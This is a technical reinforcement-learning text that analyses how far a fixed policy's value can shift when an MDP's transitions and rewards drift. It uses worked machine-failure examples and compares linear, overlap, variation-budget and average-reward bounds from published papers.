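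*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* cites Lobel and Parr for the claim that the horizon and error terms in simulation bounds are "structurally tight", so a finer analysis cannot improve them. For a bound that uses the largest mismatch over all states, this is true only to first order, as the lower rows of the table show. The claim is more accurate for the paper's own lemma, which averages the mismatch over the states the policy visits in the real environment. If the real machine is the one that fails, it works for 50.25 discounted steps, each with a mismatch of 0.01, and has no mismatch after it fails. The total discounted mismatch is therefore 0.5025, and multiplying it by γ/(1−γ), which is 99, gives 49.75, the exact loss. If the real machine is the one that never fails, the same lemma gives 99.

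The linear form is still used to set numerical thresholds. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent adopt a new policy only if the improvement predicted by its learned model is larger than the error the model could have caused. When rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, one version of the test subtracts H(H−1)u from the predicted improvement, where u is an upper limit on the transition mismatch. This is twice the basic bound, because the model may misjudge both the old policy and the new one. No improvement can exceed H, so with H = 100 the test rejects every proposal once u reaches 0.0101. Subtracting twice the overlap bound instead would raise that cutoff to about 0.016. The change is worth making, though the test would still reject every proposal at u = 0.02.

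### A tightness example with no future

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, apply the basic bound to drift directly. They model a changing environment as a sequence of MDPs, one for each episode, where an episode is one run from start to finish. Their Theorem 1 assumes that consecutive MDPs differ by at most ε_P in transitions, measured in L1, and by at most ε_R in expected rewards. Any fixed policy's value then changes by at most

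γR_max·ε_P/(1−γ)² + ε_R/(1−γ)

from one episode to the next, and by at most δ times as much over δ episodes. Rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 and replacing L1 with TV turns the one-episode bound into the basic bound.

Chandak and colleagues' proof, like Hossain and colleagues', bounds the shift in the policy's discounted distribution over states. It takes an inequality that Achiam and colleagues derived for two policies in one environment and adapts it to one policy in two environments.

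An example with two states, one action and γ = 0 supports the claim that the theorem is tight. In the first episode, the starting state always gives a reward of +1. In the second, it gives +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, so the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.8. The transition probabilities also change, by 0.2 in L1. The theorem's bound on the change in value is 0.2, which equals the actual change.

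With γ = 0, however, only the first reward counts and the transition term is zero for any ε_P, so the equality comes entirely from the reward term. The bound would be equally tight in this example if the denominator of the transition term contained (1−γ)^5 instead of (1−γ)². The example is therefore no evidence for the (1−γ)² factor, which makes the bound large at long horizons.

Lobel and Parr's result shows that no environment can attain the one-episode bound when γ and ε_P are both above zero, because the true worst case is smaller by a factor of 1 + x. The machine that begins to fail with probability 0.01 comes as close to the bound as any pair of environments with that mismatch. With rewards from −1 to 1 and γ = 0.99, it loses 99.5 in value, while the bound is 198. The bound's coefficient is correct in the limit of very small changes, but the example with γ = 0 does not establish that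 either.

Chandak and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a policy's performance may fluctuate wildly between episodes unless the changes are so small that the problem is practically stationary. They therefore assume that performance itself changes smoothly, and they forecast it from past episodes. Their conclusion still holds after the correction, because even under the overlap bound, a change of one percentage point in the transition probabilities can remove half of the largest possible value when γ = 0.99.

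### Planning with the wrong probabilities

Mastin and Jaillet derived the improved form of the bound before Lobel and Parr's paper, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), but for a related loss. In their setting, a planner computes the best policy for estimated transition probabilities, stores it as a lookup table, and runs it in a process whose true probabilities differ from the estimates. The loss is the optimal policy's value minus the stored policy's value in the true process, whereas this report is about the change in a single policy's value between two environments.

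For rewards between 0 and 1 and a TV error of at most δ_P, they limit the loss to

2γδ_P / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−δ_P))),

which is exactly twice the overlap bound for δ_r = 0. Their undiscounted bound is likewise twice the finite-horizon formula, with H = T+1, because they count T stages and a terminal reward.

The factor of two comes from splitting the loss into two parts. One is the error in the estimated optimal value. The other, which Mastin and Jaillet call the policy error, is the stored policy's value in the model minus its value in reality. The step that bounds the policy error does not rely on the policy being optimal in the model, so their proof already contains the bound for a fixed policy.

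They reach it by working backwards from the end of the run. Let D be the largest difference between the two values. The basic bound follows from D ≤ γδ_P/(1−γ) + γD, in which all of the next step's probability carries the old error D and a further δ_P is misplaced on top. But the misplaced probability already accounts for a full swing in value, from nothing to the maximum, so only the remaining 1−δ_P can carry an earlier error. With that correction the recursion is

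D ≤ γδ_P/(1−γ) + γ(1−δ_P)D,

and solving for D gives the overlap bound. Lobel and Parr trace the fault in the usual proof to its recursion on values. Mastin and Jaillet's version shows that such a recursion works if it includes the factor 1−δ_P.

Their tight example for the undiscounted case has a single decision, between path A and path B. At each stage of path A, the true environment has probability δ_P of moving to an end state with the highest possible remaining reward, but the model assigns that probability to a worthless end state. On path B the errors are reversed, so the model assigns the probability to the valuable end state and the true environment assigns it to the worthless one. Path A also gives small rewards at each stage, chosen so that both paths have the same value in the model, equal to half of path A's true value. A negligible bonus then makes the planner choose path B,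 whose true value is almost zero.

With δ_P = 0.01 and H = 100, path A is worth 73.2, and the planner loses nearly all of it. The model undervalues A by 36.6 and overvalues B by the same amount. The rewards stay within their limits only if T ≤ (1−δ_P)/δ_P, or 99 stages here. For longer runs, the doubled bound may no longer be attainable, and it eventually becomes vacuous. In the discounted case, it becomes vacuous at the same mismatch as the basic bound, about 0.0101 at γ = 0.99, because twice the overlap bound then equals the largest possible value.

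Lobel and Parr obtain the same doubled bound by comparing each policy's value across the two environments. The single bound is enough to limit how far a deployed policy's own value can fall.

### Worst cases and ordinary environments

A tight bound is the best guarantee possible from its inputs alone. Someone who knows only that γ = 0.99 and that the transitions have moved by at most 0.01 cannot guarantee that a policy will lose less than 49.75, because there is an environment where a policy loses exactly that much. Proving a smaller bound requires more information about the environment or the policy.

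A particular policy may lose much less than the bound. To reach the bound, the policy must have been earning the maximum reward at every step. The full mismatch must also apply for as long as the two runs agree, move probability from the best possible future to the worst, and leave no way to recover. In the machine example, the loss shrinks quickly when only the first condition fails, because a machine that was already likely to fail soon has less future output to lose. Raising its failure probability by 0.01 always gives the same δ_P and the same bound, but it lowers the machine's value by 49.75 if the probability starts at zero, 16.69 if it starts at 0.01, and 8.37 if it starts at 0.02. In the last case, the bound exceeds the machine's entire value of 33.56, so it does not rule out a total loss.

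At the other extreme, Zhu and colleagues prove that the TV distance can be 1, the largest possible, while every policy's value stays the same. Suppose the machine has an indicator lamp that was always green and is now always red, and nothing depends on its colour. If the state includes the colour, the old and new next-state distributions have no overlap, but the machine's output is the same as before. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* gives a similar example of a television playing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts values perfectly even though it predicts observations badly.

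The bound also does not show whether the value rises or falls. If a repair lowers the failure probability from 0.01 to zero, the mismatch is again 0.01 and the value rises by 49.75.

Mastin and Jaillet expected tight instances to be unlikely in practice, and suggested treating the transition probabilities as random quantities with known distributions. One could then estimate likely losses, but only with a distribution over the ways the environment might change, which cannot be derived from a bound on the size of the change.

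## How drift accumulates over time steps and episodes

The bounds so far assume a known mismatch between two environments. An operator is more likely to know a rate of change, such as how much a machine's failure risk grows each day, and must calculate the mismatch by a given date from that. Let Δ_P be the largest change in the transition probabilities from one time step to the next, measured in total variation, and let Δ_r be the largest one-step change in the rewards.

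### Drift during a run

Suppose someone computes a policy's value in the snapshot at step 0 and then deploys the policy while the environment keeps drifting. Changes over several steps add up to at most their sum, so by step h the live transitions are at most hΔ_P away from the snapshot's, and the live rewards at most hΔ_r. The value-difference identity allows a different mismatch at every step, so we can insert these directly. At step h, the reward error costs at most hΔ_r. The transition error costs at most hΔ_P times H−1−h, the most that the remaining steps can pay. Adding these up over the run gives

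|V_live − V_snapshot| ≤ Δ_r·H(H−1)/2 + Δ_P·H(H−1)(H−2)/6.

With discounting, the reward terms hΔ_r carry weights γʰ and add up to γΔ_r/(1−γ)². Each transition term carries one more factor of γ and a future value of up to 1/(1−γ), so

|V_live − V_snapshot| ≤ γΔ_r/(1−γ)² + γ²Δ_P/(1−γ)³.

The transition part grows with the cube of the horizon because a longer run has more steps at which the environments can diverge, more future reward that depends on each step, and a snapshot that is further out of date by the later steps. With a constant mismatch, only the first two effects apply, so the basic bound is quadratic. The middle of the run contributes most, since the snapshot is still nearly correct at the start and little future reward remains at the end. With Δ_P = 0.0001 and H = 100, step 9 contributes at most 0.081, step 49 at most 0.245, and step 99 nothing.

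Lecarpentier and Rachelson use the same growing allowance in a planning method that prepares for the worst possible drift. Their drift limit ties each snapshot to the one before it, but searching all sequences that obey this limit is hard. They therefore let the snapshot at date t lie anywhere within L_p·|t−t₀| of the snapshot at t₀, where L_p is the drift rate in Wasserstein distance. This allows sequences that jump back and forth faster than the drift rate permits. The bound above also ignores the order of the changes. This doesn't loosen the bound in the worst case, because an environment that drifts steadily in one direction uses the full allowance at every step.

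If the reward depends on the next state, drifting transitions also change the expected reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the reward's drift rate then becomes Δ_r + Δ_P. At H = 100, this raises the total coefficient of Δ_P by only about 3%.

### A machine that wears out as it runs

Suppose the machine cannot fail at step 0, but its failure probability rises by 0.0001 per step and reaches 0.0099 at step 99. If the step-0 probability held, the machine would earn 100 over 100 steps. The bound on the loss from drift is 0.0001 × 161,700, or about 16.2, and the exact loss is 14.07.

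The bound is too high for the same reason as before: it charges for the drift even after the machine has failed. The overlap argument corrects this. At step h, the two environments still agree on at least a share 1−hΔ_P of whatever probability they shared until then, so the overlap after t steps is at least the product of these shares. This gives

|V_live − V_snapshot| ≤ Σ_t [1 − (1−tΔ_r)·(1−Δ_P)(1−2Δ_P)…(1−(t−1)Δ_P)],

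where t runs from 0 to H−1, the product is 1 for t = 0 and t = 1, and any negative factor counts as zero. For this machine, the product is exactly the probability that it is still working at step t, so its loss equals the bound.

| Horizon H | Linear bound | Overlap bound and exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.96 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| 200 | 131 | 79.7 |
| 400 | 1,059 | 274 |

Doubling the horizon from 50 to 100 steps multiplies the loss by more than seven. From 247 steps on, the linear bound exceeds the machine's total output. The true loss as a fraction of the horizon must eventually level off, but it does so late and at a high value. The machine works for 126 steps on average, whereas it would average 10,000 with a constant failure probability of 0.0001 per step.

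With γ = 0.99 and no fixed horizon, the linear bound is 98.0 and the exact loss is 34.0. The linear bound becomes vacuous once Δ_P exceeds ((1−γ)/γ)², the square of the threshold for a mismatch that stays constant throughout the run. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.0001 per step for drift and 0.01 for a constant mismatch.

The cubic growth also limits how far ahead we can forecast from a snapshot. At a drift of 0.0001 per step, the linear bound guarantees an error below 1 for runs of up to 40 steps. Halving the drift extends this limit only to 50 steps.

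### Comparisons across one step of drift

The cubic term appears only when we compare a snapshot with the live process. Two snapshots taken one step apart have a constant mismatch of at most Δ_P and Δ_r, so the basic bound applies. The same is true of two live runs that start one step apart. At every point, the second run is one date ahead of the first, and the environments at those two dates differ by at most one step of drift. In both cases the values differ by at most

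HΔ_r + Δ_P·H(H−1)/2, or Δ_r/(1−γ) + γΔ_P/(1−γ)² with discounting.

If the dates are k steps apart, the bound is k times as large. The three comparisons give the following figures for the machine over 100 steps.

| Comparison | Linear bound | Exact difference |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots at steps 0 and 1 | 0.495 | 0.493 |
| Live processes from steps 0 and 1 | 0.495 | 0.391 |
| Snapshot at step 0 and live process from step 0 | 16.2 | 14.1 |

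For transitions, the cubic bound is (H−2)/3 times the one-step bound. So in the worst case, a forecast from a snapshot is as wrong as if the snapshot had been about a third of the horizon out of date throughout the run. With discounting, the factor is γ/(1−γ), which at γ = 0.99 is equivalent to a snapshot 99 steps out of date.

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) considers an adversary that can alter the environment only slightly at each time step. For rewards between 0 and 1, its Theorem 6.2 limits the change in a fixed policy's worst-case value over t steps to

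t·(L_r/(1−γ) + γL_P/(1−γ)²),

where L_r and L_P are the per-step limits on rewards and transitions. L_P is an L1 distance, so in total variation the transition coefficient is twice that of the basic bound.

The growth is linear in t even though the environment changes at every time step, because the proof compares consecutive snapshots of the environment and treats each as stationary. Its central inequality therefore describes how values calculated for two dates can differ. It does not cover the error from using today's snapshot to predict a run that starts today, which requires the cubic bound.

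### Drift between episodes

Many systems run in episodes, such as one shift or one customer visit, and change little within each. Chandak and colleagues bound the change over δ episodes by adding up the changes from each episode to the next, so their bound is proportional to δ. Tightening the bound on each change would not stop this growth, because the sum would still include another worst-case change for each additional episode.

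The bound levels off if we add up the mismatches first and then convert the total into value once. After k episodes with a transition drift of Δ_P each, the mismatch is at most kΔ_P, and the overlap bound for that mismatch never exceeds the horizon. The table uses episodes of 100 steps and a drift of 0.0001 per episode. The last column also gives the exact loss for a machine that never fails in the first episode and whose failure probability then rises by 0.0001 each episode.

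| Episodes elapsed | Mismatch | Linear bound | Overlap bound and exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.495 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.79 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 24.8 | 21.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 99.0 | 56.6 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 248 | 80.1 |

The loss in a single episode grows at most linearly, but the total loss since deployment can grow with the square of the number of episodes, because each episode is worse than the last. If each of the first 100 episodes starts with a working machine, the total loss is about 2,000 out of a possible 10,000. The linear bound gives 2,450.

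A drift rate needs a unit of time. If the failure probability rises by 0.0001 per *step* and the machine starts each 100-step episode immediately after the last, the mismatch between consecutive episodes is 0.01. The loss that the table shows after 100 episodes could then occur after one.

### Variation budgets

A single drift rate has to cover the fastest change, even if the environment doesn't change most of the time. A variation budget instead adds up the changes over a period. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) defines one budget for rewards and one for transitions. Each budget takes the largest change across all states and actions at each step from one episode to the next, then sums these changes over all steps and episodes. This compares the same step in consecutive episodes, so an environment that changes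 in the same way during every episode has a budget of zero.

Let B_r be the reward budget and B_P the transition budget in total variation. The identity then limits the change in a fixed policy's value between any two episodes in the period to

B_r + (H−1)·B_P.

The weight H−1 is the most reward that can remain after a transition, and is twice the average over an episode. The maximum is used because the budget does not record at which step the changes occurred. They could all have affected the first step, when the most reward is still to come.

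Algorithms that adapt to drift often combine the reward and transition budgets into a single number, and recent papers weight them differently. Nonaka and colleagues bound the change in optimal action values by the reward budget plus half the L1 transition budget times the largest optimal value still obtainable at a later step. This is the same kind of bound as the one above, but it uses the actual future value instead of its upper limit. RestartQ-UCB, the earlier algorithm by Mao and colleagues that Nonaka and colleagues set out to improve, multiplies the L1 budget by H. If an episode gives a single unit of reward at the end, the largest future value is 1 regardless of the episode's length. The weight on total variation is then 1 under Nonaka and colleagues' lemma and 2H in RestartQ-UCB.

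*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) applies a budget to web agents, which are AI programs that operate websites. The agents reuse skills they learned on an earlier version of a site, or on the same site before it began to malfunction. Each of the benchmark's 355 tasks, spread across three web systems, keeps the same goal while the site changes. The agents struggled most when pop-up windows blocked their actions. A pop-up changes where a click leads, so in MDP terms it is a change in transitions.

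Their budget takes the largest change at any step between consecutive episodes and adds up the reward changes plus H times the L1 transition changes. Because it counts only one step per episode, we must multiply it by H to bound a change in value. The budget is part of their analysis of an idealized planner, and they note that deployed web agents act on page contents and browser states without an explicit MDP. The analysis therefore does not measure drift on any real website.

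For discounted problems, *Tracking Drift* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total movement of the optimal action values by 1/(1−γ) times the sum of Δ_r + γV_max·Δ_P over time. Here Δ_P is measured in L1 distance, V_max is the largest possible value, and the action values include a bonus for acting randomly.

The table shows each formula's weight on a unit of transition change, measured in total variation, relative to a unit of reward change. The values are for H = 100 or γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no bonus for randomness.

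| Formula | Weight on transitions |
|---|---|
| Basic bound, finite horizon, same mismatch at every step | 49.5 |
| Nonaka and colleagues | At most 99 |
| RestartQ-UCB | 200 |
| Chen and colleagues | 200 |
| Basic bound, discounted | 99 |
| Wang and colleagues | 198 |

### Path length and net change

A variation budget is a path length, meaning the total distance the environment has travelled. A fixed policy's value in a snapshot depends only on the environment at that moment. Path length is an upper limit on the environment's net change. The two can be equal when the drift keeps going in one direction, but they can be very different when the drift is seasonal.

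Suppose the machine's failure probability rises from 0.01 in January to 0.02 in July and returns to 0.01 by the next January. The policy's value in the January snapshot is 50.25 every year, so its net change over ten years is zero. Over the same period, the transitions change by a total of 0.02 each year, or 0.2 in all. If we treated that path length as a mismatch, with γ = 0.99, the basic bound would be 1,980 and the overlap bound 95.2, although the value can shift by at most 100. Even between January and July, the mismatch is only 0.01 and the difference in value is 16.69.

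The same problem arises within a run. Suppose the failure probability rises from zero by 0.0001 per step for ten steps, falls back to zero over the next ten, and repeats this cycle for 100 steps. The bound based on the drift rate is still 16.2. If d_h is the actual distance between the transitions at step h and those at step 0, we can use it in place of hΔ_P:

|V_live − V_snapshot| ≤ Σ_h d_h·(H−1−h), when the rewards are constant.

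This bound is 2.45, close to the machine's loss of about 2.4. When the distance from the starting environment is known, the bound should therefore use that distance instead of the sum of successive changes.

The measured path length also depends on how often the environment is measured. In the seasonal example, measuring every January gives a budget of zero, while measuring every January and July gives 0.02 a year. If the measurements contain random error, each new one adds some apparent movement, so the estimated budget keeps growing even if the environment has not changed.

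### Fluctuation around a base environment

Csáji and Monostori limit how far the environment can be from a fixed *base* environment, rather than its path length. In their (ε,δ)-MDP, the transitions at each time step may differ from the base transitions by at most ε in the long run, and the costs by at most δ. The definition doesn't limit the speed of change, so the environment may jump from one side of the base to the other at every step forever, which would give it an infinite variation budget.

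This model generalizes the earlier ε-MDP, in which only the transitions could vary and the bound on their variation applied at all times. Csáji and Monostori let costs vary too, and they require closeness only in the limit, so they allow a finite number of large deviations. Their example is a production system in which workers' fatigue and mood or the quality of materials affect how long tasks take. Including all of these factors would probably make the model too complex to solve, so they treat them as fluctuations around an average system.

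Applying their value bounds once, with ε in L1 distance, limits the long-run gap between the optimal value at any date and in the base environment to

d(ε,δ) = εγC/(1−γ)² + δ/(1−γ),

where C is the largest absolute cost in the base environment. The same estimate holds for a fixed policy. It does not grow with time, but two dates can lie on opposite sides of the base, so the gap between their values can be twice as large.

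The seasonal machine fits this model well. With a base failure probability of 0.015, its transitions never differ from the base by more than 0.005 in total variation. At γ = 0.99, the overlap bound limits the difference in value to 33.1, and this limit is the same in the fiftieth year as in the first. The actual difference is at most 10.0, because the base machine has a value of 40.2 and the seasonal snapshots range from 33.6 to 50.3.

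A machine that keeps wearing out does not fit Csáji and Monostori's definition, because it eventually leaves any small neighbourhood of its original condition. A variation budget describes it better, at least over a limited period. After a single permanent change, the definition lets us take the *new* environment as the base and set ε and δ to zero. This is correct in the limit, but it doesn't measure how much value a policy trained before the change has lost.

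Under this model, guarantees for learning algorithms are also informative only when drift is small. Csáji and Monostori prove that Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of each action, ends up within 4d(ε,δ)/(1−γ) of the base environment's optimal values. At γ = 0.99, this bound is 400 times d(ε,δ), so when costs lie between 0 and 1, it is informative only if d(ε,δ) is below 0.25.

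They keep the discount factor fixed because changing it has the same effect on the optimal value as changing the costs. If the factor moves from γ₁ to γ₂, we can keep γ₁ and add (γ₂−γ₁) times the expected next-step value under γ₂ to each cost. In the earlier example, where a single state costs 1 per step, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the value from 100 to 200. The adjusted cost is 1 + 0.005 × 200 = 2, and a cost of 2 per step at γ = 0.99 also gives a value of 200. Raising the discount factor by 0.005 therefore corresponds to a δ of 1, which is as large as the original cost.

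### Length, curvature and switches of the best action

The route an environment takes can still matter to a system that keeps adapting. Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, describe drift as a smooth path of environments, indexed by τ from 0 to 1, and measure three properties of it:

- *Length* adds up the speed of the drift in rewards and transitions. It weights transitions by how steeply the optimal value varies between neighbouring states.
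- *Curvature* adds up changes in that speed or direction. It is zero if the rewards and transitions move in a straight line at constant speed, and large if they oscillate.
- The *kink penalty* covers points where two actions tie for best and the optimal choice can switch. It grows when the gap between the best and second-best action stays small for longer.

Their Theorem 5.4 limits the change in the optimal action values between two points on the path to

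length/(1−γ)² + curvature/(1−γ)³ + kink penalty.

In the example of the machine with two speeds, the optimal value has a kink where the best action changes. The slow setting earns 0.9 per step, fails with probability 0.005 and is worth 60.20. Suppose only the failure probability at normal speed rises. Normal speed is the better choice until that probability reaches about 0.0067, where both settings are worth 60.20. Beyond that point, the slow setting is better and the optimal value stays at 60.20, while a fixed policy of running at normal speed keeps losing value as the probability rises.

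When the optimal action switches, the optimal value changes slope but does not jump, because the two actions are equally good at that moment. A fixed policy never switches, so its value does not change slope there. The length of the drift path is therefore enough to bound the change in a fixed policy's value, and the bound needs no extra terms for curvature or kinks.

The extra terms are not needed to bound changes in the optimal value either. The optimal value is the largest of the values of all fixed policies, so if none of these can change faster than a certain rate, neither can their maximum. Csáji and Monostori's bounds on optimal values depend only on the distance between the two environments, even if the best action changes many times in between. Curvature and kinks are better understood as measures of how hard it is for an algorithm to keep up with the best policy.

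Zhang and colleagues test the theorem on small ring-shaped environments where they can compute the optimal values exactly. They build one path dominated by length, one by curvature and one with frequent near-ties. The bound exceeds the true change by what they call a modest constant factor, and the change is larger on high-curvature paths than on others of similar length. They also report that a second-order bound, which includes curvature, is much tighter than a first-order one on curved paths. But in their theorems, the second-order bound is the first-order bound plus a nonnegative term, so it cannot be tighter for the same inputs. The plotted bounds presumably use a different calculation.

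Experiments with learning agents support the broader point that the pattern of drift matters. Wang and colleagues trained a standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, under several patterns of change and compared its total reward with that in a steady environment. On simulated walking and running robots, total reward was 33% lower under abrupt changes, 32% lower under periodic ones and 24% lower under linear drift. Abrupt changes also reduced reward more than linear drift did in their other two groups of tasks. These agents were learning throughout, so their losses include reward lost while they adapted to each change.

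## Environments that recover: mixing and long-run average reward

The basic bound assumes that one bad transition can eliminate all future reward. This is true of a machine that fails permanently. If a crew can repair the machine, a failure loses only the output missed until it works again, however long the run lasts. A recovery time can then replace the horizon in the bounds.

Suppose the crew repairs a failed machine before the next step with probability u. A working machine still earns 1 per step and fails with probability q. Both probabilities start at 0.1, and then wear raises q to 0.12, a transition mismatch of 0.02.

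### How long a failure matters

Before the wear sets in, a machine that starts out working earns 1 more at the first step than one that starts out failed. One step later, the two machines are working with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the expected difference is 0.8. Each further step multiplies the difference by 0.8, so the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. Starting with a failed machine therefore lowers the expected total reward by about 5, whether the run lasts 100 steps or a million.

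A process *mixes* if its distribution over states loses its dependence on the starting state in this way. *Markov Chain Estimation, Approximation, and Aggregation for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Ortner, 2025) defines the mixing time as the number of steps until the distribution from every starting state is within a chosen distance of the long-run distribution. For this machine, the TV distance after t steps is 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ, which falls below 0.01 at step 18.

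Some processes need several steps before they forget anything. If a repair always takes exactly two steps, a working machine and one that has just failed cannot be in the same state one step later. Over two steps, however, the distributions from any two starting states come within 0.19 of each other. In general, suppose that over any block of m steps the distributions from any two starts come within a TV distance β < 1. After k blocks, the distance is at most βᵏ, so the expected rewards at each of the next m steps differ by at most βᵏ. The total advantage of one start over another is then at most

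m(1 + β + β² + …) = m/(1−β).

For the machine with random repairs, m = 1 and β = 0.8 give 5, which is the true figure. With two-step repairs, m = 2 and β = 0.19 give 2.47, which is above the true figure of 1.67.

This limit applies to the span of future value, which multiplies δ_P in the value-difference identity. Over H steps, the transition part of the bound becomes (H−1)·δ_P·m/(1−β), and only one of the two environments needs to mix this fast. When q rises to 0.12, the basic bound for 100 steps is 99 and the new bound is 9.9, while a machine that starts in working order actually loses 4.57.

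Recovery also tightens the bound when the environment drifts during the run. If q starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.0001 per step, the earlier bound on the error of a 100-step forecast is 16.2. Capping the span at 5 lowers the bound to 2.4, while the exact error is about 1.1. With the cap, the transition term grows with the square of the horizon instead of the cube.

### Average reward and bias

The *stationary distribution* μ of a policy is a distribution over states that a step leaves unchanged. The machine works u/(u+q) of the time, which is 50% at first and 45.45% after the wear. The long-run *average reward* g is the mean reward per step under μ, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.4545.

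The *bias* h(s) is the expected sum of all future rewards from state s after subtracting g at every step. The difference h(s) − h(s′) is how much more a run earns in total from s than from s′. The unworn machine has a bias of 2.5 when working and −2.5 when failed, so the span is 5. Average reward and bias together satisfy the Poisson equation, the counterpart of the Bellman equation:

g + h(s) = r^π(s) + (P^π h)(s),

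where r^π and P^π are the rewards and transitions averaged over the policy's choice of action. Ortner shows that the expected reward over T steps never differs from Tg by more than the span of h. From a working start, the unworn machine earns 52.5 over 100 steps, against a Tg of 50.

These results require the policy to be *unichain*, meaning that wherever it starts, it ends up in the same group of states and keeps returning to all of them. They do not strictly require mixing. In one of Ortner's examples, the process alternates for ever between two states with rewards 0 and 1. It does not mix, because it returns to its starting state every second step, but its average reward is 0.5 from either state and the biases differ by only 0.5.

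### The average-reward identity

Let hats mark the new environment again, and average both sides of the old Poisson equation over the new stationary distribution μ̂. A step in the new environment leaves μ̂ unchanged, so the average of h equals the average of P̂h. Substituting this on the left and subtracting the result from ĝ, the average of r̂, gives

ĝ − g = E_{s∼μ̂, a∼π}[ (r̂ − r)(s,a) + ((P̂ − P)h)(s,a) ].

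The change in average reward is the reward difference plus the transition difference applied to the old bias, averaged over the states that the policy visits in the new environment. The identity holds for drift of any size. The policy must be unichain in the old environment, but the new one may have any structure, provided that μ̂ is the share of time the policy spends in each state from its actual start. Bounding each term gives

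|ĝ − g| ≤ δ_r + δ_P·span(h) ≤ δ_r + δ_P·m/(1−β).

The worn machine works 45.45% of the time, and each working step moves 0.02 of probability to a state whose bias is 5 lower. The average reward therefore falls by 0.4545 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.04545. The bound is larger, at 0.1, because it applies the mismatch to failed steps as well. If wear also slowed the repairs, with u falling from 0.1 to 0.08, the mismatch would still be 0.02, but the average reward would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, a loss equal to the bound.

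Multiplying a discounted value by 1−γ puts it on the same per-step scale as average reward. At γ = 0.99, the basic discounted bound becomes 1.98, which is vacuous because no average can exceed 1. The overlap bound becomes 0.66, and the actual discounted change, from a working start, is 0.046 per step.

The discounted bound is a special case of the average-reward bound. If the process jumps back to its starting state with probability 1−γ after each step, its long-run average reward is (1−γ) times the discounted value. The bias of this restarting process has the same span as the discounted value function, at most 1/(1−γ), and its transition mismatch is γδ_P. Substituting these into the average-reward bound gives δ_r + γδ_P/(1−γ), which is the basic bound times 1−γ. The basic bound therefore corresponds to one artificial recovery per effective horizon, whatever the environment. An environment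 that recovers sooner by itself has a smaller bound.

### Ways of measuring recovery

Published bounds use several measures of recovery time, the simplest being the expected time to travel from one state to another. Ortner shows that h(s) − h(s′) is at most the expected time to get from s to s′, since a run gains at most one unit of reward per step on the way. Applying the same argument from the worse state gives a bound that is more useful to an operator. A failed machine falls behind by at most g per step until it works again, so a failure reduces total reward by at most g times the expected repair time. In this example the bound is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which equals the actual loss.

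Ortner's bound for a fixed policy uses a version of Kemeny's constant, η, the expected time to reach a state drawn at random from the stationary distribution. This time is the same from every starting state. In TV units, the bound is δ_r + ηδ_P, and for the machine η is 1/(q+u) = 5. The chapter's formula for two-state chains gives twice this value, which does not match the chapter's own definition. Ortner assumes that the same transitions are possible in both environments, but the identity shows that the bound for a fixed policy holds without this assumption.

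A lemma in *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) also allows any new environment. It shows that a unichain policy's average reward changes by at most (1 + span(h)) times a distance that adds the reward difference to the L1 transition difference. The paper also bounds how much the recovery time can change. Let T be the longest expected time to reach some state that the policy keeps revisiting. If the transitions move by at most 1/(2T) in total variation, and every transition that was possible remains possible, the expected times at most double. For a ten-step repair time, the limit on the transition change is 0.05, and lowering u from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the repair time to exactly 20 steps. An operator who applies the average-reward bound to successive changes has to update the span each time, because slower recovery means the next change can shift the average reward further.

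Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, describe recovery by a mixing rate ρ. They assume that, for every policy and in every environment that occurs, the state distribution after t steps is within Cρᵗ of the stationary distribution in total variation distance. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a fixed policy's average reward differs between two environments by at most the reward mismatch plus 4M times the L1 transition difference, where M is 1/(1−ρ) plus the number of steps before Cρᵗ falls to 1. The mixing rate ρ replaces the discount factor, and 1/(1−ρ) replaces the effective horizon.

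For the machine, C = 1 and ρ = 0.8 give M = 5 and a bound of 0.8, eight times the bound from the span. Using L1 without halving it accounts for a factor of two, and a loose allowance for the range of the rewards accounts for the remaining factor of four. Jali and colleagues use the lemma to analyse how quickly a learning algorithm's losses grow, and these constant factors do not affect the growth rate.

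### Optimal average reward under drift

*Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Gajane and Auer, 2019) bounds how much the *optimal* average reward can change when rewards and transitions both change over time. The changes in optimal average reward, added up over time, are at most the reward budget plus D times the L1 transition budget. Here D is the diameter, the longest expected time to get from one state to another under the fastest policy for that trip. For a single change, Ortner's 2025 chapter halves the transition term to Dδ_P in TV units.

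The diameter limits the span of an optimal policy's bias, but not that of an arbitrary fixed policy. Suppose an operator can switch a machine on or off at any step, so D = 1. Power cuts stop the running machine with probability 0.001 per step, and the fixed policy restarts it with probability only 0.001 per step. If the risk of a cut doubles, the optimal average reward falls from 0.999 to 0.998, because an optimal policy restarts the machine at once. The fixed policy's average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Its bias has a span of 500, so Dδ_P would understate the possible loss by a factor of 500. The diameter is valid for a fixed policy only if it is recomputed with only that policy's choices allowed.

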